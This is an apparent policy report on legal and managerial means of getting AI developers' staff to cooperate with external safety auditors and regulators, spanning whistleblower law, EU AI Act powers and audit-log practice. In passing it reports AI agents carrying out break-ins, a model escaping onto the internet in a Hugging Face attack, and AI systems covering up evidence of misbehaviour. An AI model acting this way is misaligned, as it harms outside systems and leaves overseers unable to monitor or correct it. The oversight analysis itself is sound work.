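In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, accusing OpenAI of using illegal severance, confidentiality and employment agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley then pressed the company over whether it was silencing staff who wanted to speak to federal authorities (Press Herald, 2024). In a letter to Altman published by the Office of Senator Schatz, other senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to ban retaliation and provide channels for whistleblowers, and asked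 whether OpenAI did the same itself.

The complaint and the letters concerned employees' right to speak to public authorities, which US law already protected to some extent. An employee who speaks to a private auditor has a weaker claim to legal protection.

### Does whistleblower law cover private auditors?

In California, as in most of the United States, an employer can generally dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. OpenAI therefore did not have to prove misconduct before dismissing the three researchers. To challenge a dismissal as retaliation, an employee has to show that they were really dismissed for doing something the law protects.

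Whistleblower laws usually specify whom they protect, what those people may reveal, and who may receive it. The table compares the main laws and one bill. It includes the United Kingdom because several developers have staff there and its law comes closest to covering auditors.

| Law | Status in late 2026 | Who may receive a protected report | What the report must concern | Is a private auditor covered? |
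|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | The company's reporting channel, public authorities and, under certain conditions, the public | A breach of the AI Act | Only if the company has authorised the auditor to receive reports |
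| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill, introduced in May 2025 | Federal officials, Congress, a manager, or someone working for the employer who can address the problem | A security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a serious danger | Not named |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | In force | The employer, certain regulators, others in limited cases, and outsiders reached through a procedure the employer has authorised | Among other things, a crime, a breach of a legal duty, or a danger to health or safety | Possibly, if the employer has authorised such a procedure |

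SB 53 is the most relevant law for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both based in San Francisco. Its retaliation rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An embedded evaluator with employee-level access is still not an employee, so a researcher who tells METR about a danger has not told a colleague in the legal sense.

The act defines a catastrophic risk narrowly: it must involve a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that such a risk exists, but many of the worries that auditors want to hear about would not meet the definition.

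If a report qualifies, the employee has a fairly strong position in court. They have to show that the report probably contributed to their dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

The OpenAI researchers' legal protection could therefore depend on whom they warn. If Korbak told a manager that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models, the act might protect him, provided he had reasonable cause to see a danger of the kind it describes. It would not protect him for telling METR the same thing. No court appears to have ruled on such a case.

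SB 53 also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. An employee who uses that channel and also talks to an auditor might be protected for the report to the company, but would still not be protected for the conversation with the auditor.

EU law offers more scope for protecting employees who talk to auditors. Companies may have an outside party run their internal reporting channel, and the directive's preamble gives auditors as an example. A developer could therefore appoint an auditor to receive reports, and employees who reported to the auditor would have the same protection as if they had reported to the company. Without such an appointment, a private conversation with an auditor does not fit any of the protected routes. It does not count as public disclosure, because the information never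 reaches the public.

The directive also covers some people who are not employees, including contractors and people working under a contractor's supervision. An embedded evaluator at a developer's European office might therefore also be protected if they reported a breach to the authorities. The European Commission's AI Office has had an online tool for such reports since November 2025. It is much less certain whether someone employed in San Francisco could rely on these rules against an American employer.

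Under the UK act, a worker who tells an outsider something through a procedure the employer has authorised is treated as having told the employer. A lawyer could argue that an agreement inviting staff to speak to METR is such a procedure. The worker would still have to disclose something the act covers and reasonably believe that the disclosure was in the public interest. Few AI auditing arrangements are old enough for a court to have considered the argument.

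Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with support from both parties. It would let employees seek reinstatement and back pay, and it would stop employers from using private arbitration agreements to keep cases out of court. Its list of protected recipients includes another individual "working for the employer" who can investigate or address the problem. An auditor paid by the developer might fit that description, but METR, which takes no payment for its risk assessments and insists on its independence, would probably have a weaker case. Congress has not enacted the bill, which will lapse if it isn't enacted before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

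Federal trade secret law protects employees who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. An employee who is unsure about a document can therefore show it to their own lawyer for that purpose, but this protection doesn't cover showing it to an auditor such as METR.

Lawmakers have some reason to limit who can receive protected disclosures. Governments have legal duties to protect confidential information and the power to act on it, whereas anyone can call themselves an auditor. If the law protected disclosures to any outside safety group, an employee could pass a valuable training method to a friend at a small nonprofit and claim protection. This concern is weaker when the developer has vetted the auditors, let them into its offices and bound them to a confidentiality agreement.

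Adding auditors to the list would still leave most conversations with them unprotected, because whistleblower laws cover reports of crimes, breaches and serious dangers, while a contact person mostly explains how things work. The OpenAI researchers who looked up timestamps for METR and explained how they had selected transcripts were not reporting wrongdoing. A law that protected answers like theirs would have to forbid retaliation for cooperating with an audit the employer had agreed to, even when the answers reveal no wrongdoing. It would also have to let the employer punish real leaks, so someone would still need to decide which disclosures count as leaks.

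## What can the law make a developer's staff hand over?

Very few laws oblige anyone to answer an auditor. Whistleblower laws only protect some employees who choose to speak. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand records and access to models from developers that operate in the EU, and to fine those that refuse. No AI law now in force in the EU or the United States gives a private auditor such as METR a similar right, though Illinois will create one in 2028.

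The table lists the rules in force first and promises last. All of them place the duty on the company, not on individual engineers.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who can demand information | How fast | What the developer can hold back | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; the Commission can enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026 | The Commission and experts it appoints | Each request sets a deadline | The Act lists no exceptions, but requests must be necessary for their purpose | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
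| California's SB 53 | In force | State officials receive reports, but nobody can demand an audit | 15 days for most serious incidents | Trade secrets and security details in published documents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | State officials, as in California | 72 hours for serious incidents | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
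| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027; audits start in 2028 | An independent auditor hired by the developer | Once a year, with no deadline for each document | Material the auditor does not reasonably need | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A bill in Congress | Nobody yet | – | Everything | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary commitments | External evaluators chosen by the developer | At least 20 business days of testing in most cases | Whatever goes beyond "appropriate" access | None of its own |
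| White House accord | A voluntary promise | Nobody | – | Everything | None |

### What the European Commission can demand

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers that the Commission can use in sequence: requesting information, evaluating a model, and ordering the developer to make changes. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, does most of this work.

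An information request can cover the technical documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information the European Commission needs in order to check whether a developer complies. The Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for a bad answer. The company's legal representatives reply on its behalf. Its lawyers can also reply, but the company remains responsible if they leave something out.

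The AI Office can test the model itself if the answers are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, which is roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. *Article 92* allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts and to request access that includes source code.

The detailed rules go further than anything OpenAI has agreed with its evaluators. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on, and "all levels of access granted to employees". The European Commission can also tell a developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

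Developers can object to an expert they consider biased, but they have no veto. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with that developer or a competitor over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation doesn't require the Commission to reject experts with such contracts, but the contracts could count against several of the organisations that know most about these models.

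A developer cannot refuse a request just because the answer contains a trade secret, but the Commission must keep business secrets confidential, and its experts must commit to doing the same. In formal proceedings, the Commission can ask the developer to justify each claim of secrecy, and may treat the information as non-confidential if the developer fails to respond.

Other limits may come from European competition law. In *Orkem* (1989), the EU's highest court held that the European Commission can compel a company to supply facts and documents but not to admit that it broke the law. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the court refused to treat advice from a company's in-house lawyers as privileged. No court appears to have decided whether either rule applies to AI developers.

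*Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a developer for ignoring a request, refusing access to a model, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission has to show intent or negligence. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of up to €900 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to respond.

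Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission summon an engineer for an interview. By contrast, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, lets the Commission inspect premises and interview anyone who consents. Under the AI Act's rules for models, the Commission learns what an engineer knows mainly through whoever drafts the company's answer.

### The first requests

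The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

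Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of advanced models and covered safety, security, external evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a step before a possible formal investigation.

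It is not entirely clear that the companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". In the AI Office's work on certain AI systems, as opposed to models, a company can ignore a simple request, though it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. It has to reply only if the request is made by formal decision. Article 91, which governs models, makes no such distinction and states that the provider "shall supply" the information. Mondaq calls the August requests legally binding, and the wording of Article 91 supports this. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, all the companies had answered by early November, so none of them tested whether it could refuse.

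In October the Commission turned to the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, relaying a Euronews report, says the Commission was not satisfied with the information the two companies had volunteered. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, announced on 9 November that the AI Office had sent both companies more specific questions three days earlier. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which ones had happened in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed since.

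The Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had done so. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she told reporters that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Anthropic's overlooked test sessions are an example, and the law cannot make a company report something it has not noticed.

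The Act may not apply to these incidents. It generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed its reach for this reason. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

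That interpretation would cover the most serious incidents, but only after the harm had occurred. The lawyers' interpretation leaves a developer free to run a dangerous model internally as long as it never sells access. A court may have to choose between the two interpretations. According to *EU will offenbar formelle Untersuchungen gegen OpenAI und Anthropic einleiten*, Investing.com's summary of a Bloomberg report, the Commission plans formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps not before January. No AI developer appears to have been fined under these powers so far.

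### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of very capable models to evaluate them, and the Act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate. This is less strict than what Virkkunen told the Portuguese reporters, which was that the Act obliges these developers to use external experts for testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, contains a firmer commitment to use outsiders.

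Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip external evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if they searched early and still found no qualified evaluator. The second exception is easier to use while few qualified evaluators exist.

The Code gives examples of what evaluators may need, such as internal access to the model, its system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results. The appropriate level of access depends on the risk and the test, so the developer is the first to judge how much to give. Under the Code, signatories should also give some independent evaluators free access after a model's release, and should not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules.

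The Code's terms on risk culture come closest to addressing whether staff will speak frankly. Signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The Code suggests that senior managers set an example, that staff be able to challenge decisions, and that companies survey staff anonymously on whether they feel comfortable raising concerns. An auditor could ask for the survey results, though the Code does not give auditors a right to see them.

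A developer that breaks the Code does not automatically break the law, but the Commission must take the Code's commitments into account when it sets a fine. If a developer of the most capable models has not signed the Code, it must show some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

### American laws and bills

Illinois has the only US AI law that requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its audit requirement a year later. From then on, developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power must hire an auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor must check compliance with the act and assess the company's internal controls, meaning its procedures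 for ensuring compliance.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the act. The developer can make auditors read documents on its premises, stop them from taking notes or copies, and bind them to confidentiality. It can pay them, but the payment can't depend on what they find, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other.

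Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and security details, but it must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. A state official who doubts a redaction may therefore know less than the auditor the developer paid.

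The Senate text also lacks a specific penalty for refusing an auditor's request. It lists fines for failing to have an audit, failing to publish a required document, and making false statements, among other things. The attorney general could argue that an audit without the necessary documents is not the audit the act requires. But only the attorney general can sue, so an auditor who is refused cannot go to court to enforce the right of access.

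Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that neither California nor New York has a similar audit requirement. Both states rely mainly on published safety policies and incident reports, and incident reporting has limits. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk.

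Two California bills from the 2025–26 session dealt with auditing, but neither had become law by July 2026, and any bill the legislature had not passed by the end of August lapsed. SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have given a developer a defence against some lawsuits, and so a financial reason to answer the certifier's questions. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct, but it would not have given auditors a right to a developer's records.

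The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, creates no duties unless Congress enacts it before the current term ends in January. DLA Piper also cites the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft by two federal legislators, as an example of a proposal that includes independent audits. A discussion draft comes before a bill.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force either. Its signatories promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The text leaves open what the auditor may see, so a signatory that withheld a document might not even be breaking its promise.

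An older federal law does apply to individual employees. It makes knowingly giving a federal agency a materially false statement on a matter within its authority a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. CAISI, which tests unreleased models, belongs to a federal agency, so an engineer who deliberately lies to it about a model could be prosecuted, even though the developer had no duty to invite CAISI in. The law would not cover the same lie to METR.

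### The duty not to mislead a financial auditor

Financial auditors have much stronger protection. Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes it illegal to fraudulently influence, coerce, manipulate or mislead the auditor of a US-listed company in order to make the company's financial statements materially misleading. The ban applies to the company's directors and officers, and to anyone acting under their direction.

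Rule 13b2-2 of the Securities and Exchange Commission bars directors and officers from making materially false statements to an auditor, or from leaving out a material fact needed to keep their other statements from being misleading. The ban on omissions covers answers that are literally accurate but create a false impression. When someone puts pressure on an auditor, the Commission needs to show only that they knew or should have known that the pressure could make the accounts misleading.

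Managers, usually the chief executive and the chief financial officer, also sign a letter to the auditor confirming, among other things, that they have made all financial records available and disclosed any fraud they know of. METR's assurance checklist works similarly, but METR had to negotiate for its answers. Without a signed letter, a financial auditor cannot give the accounts a clean opinion and will ordinarily withdraw or decline to give any opinion.

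A listed company has to file audited accounts, and the regulator does not accept an audit opinion that leaves out an area because managers withheld the records. Openly refusing an auditor therefore harms the company even without a fine. An AI developer usually needs no auditor's opinion to release a model, so if an evaluator reports that it lacked access, the developer suffers only some damage to its reputation.

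In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 lets a company's financial auditor require any officer or employee to provide information and explanations. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the auditor a materially misleading answer can go to prison for up to two years. Failing to answer promptly is also an offence, unless answering was not reasonably practicable.

Several AI laws cover part of this, but none covers all of it. The EU's AI Act punishes incomplete or misleading answers, including negligent ones, but only when the company gives them to the Commission. California's SB 53 and the Illinois act prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. Neither specifies a recipient, so a lie to an auditor could count. Both exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith, and both fine the company. New York's act also penalises false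 statements by developers. None of the four laws explicitly prohibits staff from misleading auditors, and none requires managers to sign a letter like the one in a financial audit.

The closest European equivalent is the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year. They must give the auditors access to relevant data and premises, answer their oral and written questions, and not hamper the audit. These duties already apply to Google and Meta for services such as Google Search and Facebook, but the audits check compliance with platform rules and do not cover unreleased AI models.

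### A manager declines to share the logs

A single refused request illustrates the differences. An auditor is checking how a developer controls a research model that only its employees use, and she asks for a month of logs. The team's manager declines because the logs would reveal how the company trains its models.

The manager's refusal to hand over the logs breaks no AI law currently in force in California. The auditor's only rights come from her contract. If that contract resembles METR's with Anthropic, she can publish that she did not receive the logs. The company must not make a materially misleading public statement about how well it manages catastrophic risk, but it can say nothing. The legal position in New York will be much the same from January.

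From 2028, an auditor in Illinois will have a better argument for seeing the logs. A developer must describe in its published safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and the audit covers whether it follows that framework. The logs may well be reasonably necessary to check this. If so, the developer could cite trade secrets to make the auditor read them in a locked room, but not to withhold them. The manager could still claim that a summary is enough. If the auditor disagrees, she can describe the problem in her report or refuse to certify it, but the attorney general may not act on it. If the team has deleted the logs, she may have no remedy, because the Senate text requires developers to keep audit reports but does not mention logs.

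A private evaluator could obtain no more in the EU than in California, except through the Code's terms. The Commission could ask for the same logs under Article 91. The developer's lawyers would probably reply that the Act does not cover the model. The Act's preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model had escaped onto the internet, or if the company had used it to build or monitor a product sold in Europe. If the Commission won, the company could face the 3% fine, but the manager would pay nothing.

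If a financial auditor could not see records that mattered to a listed company's accounts, she would tell the board's audit committee that she could not sign off on the accounts. The chief financial officer would probably contact the manager responsible for the records the same day, and the auditor would not need to sue.

### Does compulsion make staff more guarded?

Before August 2026, the Commission could see only what developers chose to show it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not yet led to an agreement on access. Agence Europe later reported that Anthropic had offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. An overseer that relies on voluntary access learns most about the companies most willing to help, which may not be the ones it should worry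 about.

Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had favoured testing by the UK AI Security Institute because it holds no regulatory power. This supports compulsion, because companies that can choose their examiner will tend to pick one that cannot fine them. But there is also a case against compulsion, because the British institute gained early access to models that the European Commission could not reach, and it helped developers find and fix safety problems.

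A legal duty to hand over material may also protect employees. If the law requires a company to hand over certain logs, the engineer who does so can hardly be accused of leaking them. Under a voluntary arrangement, the contact person has to judge what the company would tolerate, and the company may later decide that they shared too much. The protection depends on how specific the law is, since an engineer would still have to guess what a phrase like "reasonably necessary" covers.

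The main objection to compelling answers by law is that people who face penalties turn to their lawyers. When an incomplete answer can cost a company hundreds of millions of euros, it has good reason to let lawyers collect the facts, remove anything uncertain, and answer only the question asked. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's researchers mentioned message boards that models had set up in May, even though these fell outside the agreed dates. A lawyer answering written questions for OpenAI would probably have left them out.

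The objection is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on AI developers, and the answers to the Commission's August requests are not public. Voluntary audits also involve lawyers. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's published evaluations, and the company's lawyers presumably worked on the November agreements. A fine for incomplete answers also gives lawyers a reason to include awkward facts as well as to be careful.

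A regulator also needs people who can tell when an answer is evasive. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and they have to deal with every developer that operates in the EU. Outside experts could help, but the Commission would first have to find some whose recent contracts don't cast doubt on their independence.

Brundage and colleagues suggest encouraging audits without directly mandating them. Governments could require audits of companies that want public contracts, particularly in defence and health, and could clarify when AI developers need insurance. A developer could still refuse an auditor, but it would lose business, much as a listed company would if it refused its accountants. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one Sarbanes-Oxley created for accounting firms.

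Lawmakers could also compel records and formal statements while making it safer to answer questions in person. The British Companies Act does something like this for financial audits. If an auditor requires an employee to explain something, prosecutors generally cannot use the answer against that employee in a criminal trial, unless the charge is misleading the auditor. Neither the EU's rules on requests to model developers nor the Senate text of the Illinois act has a similar protection, so lawyers still have good reason to advise engineers to tell auditors very little.

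## Which management practices make staff more forthcoming?

Managers can make cautious engineers more willing to talk to auditors without waiting for a new law. They can write down what staff may share, protect people who make honest mistakes, give staff time to work with auditors, and make sure senior people hear about refusals.

Nobody appears to have tested these practices on an AI developer's staff. The evidence from other industries ranges from a randomised experiment on pollution audits in India to a nuclear regulator's opinion.

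### Rules an engineer can apply

A written rule on sharing is most useful if an engineer can apply it during a conversation. The contracts between developers and evaluators don't provide such a rule. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, confidential information includes anything about the company's technology or research that the evaluator sees, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. These clauses limit what an evaluator can publish, but they don't help an engineer decide whether to explain a training log.

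METR's confidentiality policy, which it described in February 2026, gives its own staff more practical rules. It contains rules of thumb, guidance on difficult cases, standard replies to sensitive questions, and examples. Staff may say, for instance, that one developer's model did better than another's on METR's tests of general autonomy, but should avoid saying that no developer has anything close to a certain ability. A developer could write similar guidance for its engineers about talking to METR.

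A page of guidance for staff can list what they may share with auditors or what they may not. If it lists what they may share, they need approval to share anything its writer did not foresee. A short list of what they may not share works better for auditors, who often learn most from what nobody foresaw. Anthropic uses this approach with METR, but an engineer who interprets its exception for model architecture broadly could refuse almost any question about why a model behaves as it does.

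A developer that excludes some documents from an audit can still let a few people read them. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, in which a "clean team" reads confidential documents but stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. In an audit, two named auditors could read an excluded document on site and tell their colleagues only whether it changes the conclusion.

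Companies can share some information with auditors at little risk. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that a company's own auditors should have unrestricted access to structural information, which is roughly information about who is responsible for what. Without it, audits of governance are superficial, and sharing it risks only modest damage to the company's reputation. External auditors are more likely than employees to also work with a rival, but an organisation chart would be of little use to that rival.

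Staff also need a contact person to ask about doubtful cases. The contact should have the authority to release material, a deputy, and a deadline for answering. A contact without authority can only pass messages to managers who have other priorities. Frequent changes of contact also cause trouble, because a new contact may well not know what the last one promised. In a comment on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, someone who had apparently worked on METR's early testing of Anthropic's models recalled that both organisations kept changing their points of contact as they grew, though this is only one person's memory.

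### Protection for honest mistakes

Even with clear rules, a contact person will sometimes say too much. Aviation has long experience protecting people who admit mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident and told their company, but the warning did not reach TWA.

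The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected the reports since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It removes the names before sharing the reports, and the FAA cannot use a report to punish the person who wrote it, unless the case involves an accident or a crime.

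If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it. But it waives any fine or suspension if the person meets four conditions:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the past five years.
4. The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

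NASA has received more than two million reports. Many people are evidently willing to report mistakes on these terms, but there is no comparison group, and the total does not show how many mistakes went unreported.

The four conditions are specific enough that pilots can tell in advance whether they are protected. OpenAI's assurance that it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, which Financial Express published in full, is not that specific. A developer could promise not to fire employees who accidentally tell an approved auditor something they weren't allowed to share, provided they report it within ten days. It could still punish deliberate leaks and disclosures to anyone else. The auditor would already be bound to secrecy, so the company could usually contain the damage.

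The FAA's waiver binds the FAA but not the pilot's employer. Many airlines have therefore made separate agreements with the FAA and usually a union. Under these agreements, a joint committee reviews reports, and the airline generally does not discipline people for reports the committee accepts. AI developers would need something closer to these agreements, because the employer is the one staff fear. Someone outside the employee's line of management would have to decide whether a mistake was honest.

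### A second way to speak, and private interviews

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's nuclear plants and relies on their workers to notice problems. The NRC's *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996) followed a review of how well the agency protected workers from retaliation. It advises companies to encourage workers to raise concerns with their supervisors. It also advises offering another route, such as an ombudsman or a programme that accepts anonymous reports, because even in a generally good workplace some people will not feel comfortable going to their boss.

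According to the NRC, the success of the second route depends mainly on visible management support and on how workers perceive it. Workers should therefore hear promptly what happened to their concerns. The NRC also suggests training supervisors, partly so that they don't treat someone who goes over their heads as a "problem employee". Many of the beliefs that keep people quiet are about bosses, so this advice probably applies to software companies too.

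A private interview with an auditor gives staff a similar second route. It can fail if a manager works out who said what. If four people built a monitoring system and the auditor interviews only one of them, the manager knows where any criticism came from. If the auditor interviews all four and any of them could have made the remark, a manager who guesses will be right only one time in four.

The auditor should choose the interviewees, speak to everyone if the team is small, and wait until the interviews are over before raising what anyone said. A developer may want a manager in the room to protect trade secrets. Letting employees postpone any question they are unsure they may answer, and check with the contact person afterwards, would also protect those secrets without a manager hearing the rest of the conversation.

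In its 2005 guidance, the NRC said that it expects companies to maintain a workplace where staff can raise concerns, although this is "not required by regulation". Retaliating against staff who raise concerns is illegal. The NRC can investigate and penalise it, and the worker can seek a personal remedy through the Department of Labor. The NRC also asks companies about their practices. In a letter to the operator of MURR, a research reactor at the University of Missouri, it wrote that it needed to understand how the operator made sure employees felt free to raise concerns.

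The policy statement contains no data on whether these practices work, but the NRC has sometimes required an outside check. Workers at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut had complained of retaliation, and in October 1996 the NRC ordered the plant's owner to produce a plan for handling safety concerns and hire an independent firm to oversee it. The firm surveyed and interviewed workers and reported on whether they felt able to speak up. The owner needed the NRC's permission to restart Millstone's reactors, which were already shut down. An AI auditor could use the same surveys and interviews, but it has no comparable power over the company.

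### Time for the work, and records to work from

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to get prompt answers to follow-up questions and technical help with the developer's tools, which takes staff time. An audit with 40 requests averaging six hours each would take one engineer 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. An engineer who has to fit this around a normal job is likely to put off the hardest requests.

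Managers can relieve engineers of duties other than audit work, but this will not help much if promotion still depends on releasing models. The NRC suggests that companies reward ideas for their contribution to safety as well as for the money they save. A developer could likewise count audit work in its performance reviews.

Auditors need more help from staff at the start of longer audits. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether people at a developer still understand research that AI systems have carried out. Its auditors would have the technical qualifications of subject experts, but would still have to learn the company's architecture, methods and processes. Outside auditors would have to learn much of this from staff, and would also need training materials, source code and an extended stay.

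When an audit or an incident begins, the developer should also stop routine deletion and save copies of relevant records, as companies do when they expect a lawsuit. The instruction has to reach the engineers who repair systems as well as the lawyers. Otherwise a repair can destroy records, as OpenAI's did on 6 July when it erased messages its agents had left.

The copies must also be inaccessible to the models under review. In an October 2026 post, METR argued that as AI systems start covering up evidence of misbehaviour, developers should treat the tools that record those systems' actions as critical to security. Staff may also avoid leaving records, so the developer should tell them which channels it preserves and keep personal conversations out of the archive.

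### A log of 40 requests

Suppose an auditor spends 30 working days at a developer and makes 40 requests. The developer can truthfully say that it cooperated throughout and fully or partly met 80% of the requests. A log of this hypothetical audit gives more detail, including response times, which are measured from each request to the first real answer, counting a refusal as an answer.

| What the auditor asked for | Requests | Met in full | Met in part | Refused | Median response, in working days |
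|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and organisation charts | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Test results | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Interviews | 8 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| System logs and transcripts | 10 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| All requests | 40 | 28 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The developer fully met all 12 requests for policy documents but only three of the ten requests for logs. This is unlikely to be chance. If the seven requests it did not fully meet had been spread at random across all 22, all seven would be for logs in about one audit in 1,400. The cause may still be innocent, because logs contain more secrets than policies and take longer to extract.

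Logs also typically take much longer to arrive than the overall median of four days. If the auditor asks for logs on day 5, they typically arrive on day 20, which leaves ten days to study them. An auditor who notices this delay in the first two weeks can ask for logs earlier, or for a longer visit.

The log also records the reasons for the eight refusals and what happened when the auditor appealed to a senior manager.

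| Reason for refusal | Refusals | Appeals | Reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No staff available | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Legal privilege | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Record no longer exists | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 5 |

Five of the six appeals succeeded, so most of the refusals did not reflect what senior managers wanted. Both interviews went ahead once a manager freed the time. In three of the four trade-secret cases, the company let the auditor read the material on its premises. Staff may have been citing trade secrets too readily, but four cases are too few to be sure. If senior managers normally reversed half of such refusals, there would be a 31% chance that they reversed at least three of four.

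The auditor should ask a follow-up question about the deleted record, even though nobody appealed. The log includes the date of the request, so they can check whether the record was deleted before or after the request.

A log of requests can also mislead. An auditor who added 40 requests for public documents would raise the success rate from 80% to 90% without learning anything. The auditor should therefore mark the requests its conclusions depend on before sending them, and should decide whether each answer was complete. A log also leaves out questions the auditor never asked because they were out of scope. If the full list would hint at secrets, the auditor can publish the totals and reasons and give the full list to the board.

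METR's record of its Hugging Face investigation is the closest published example, and Transluce plans a similar one at OpenAI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what Anthropic supplied, including a draft of Anthropic's internal review of its risk report. Such a list would become a log if it included dates and refusals.

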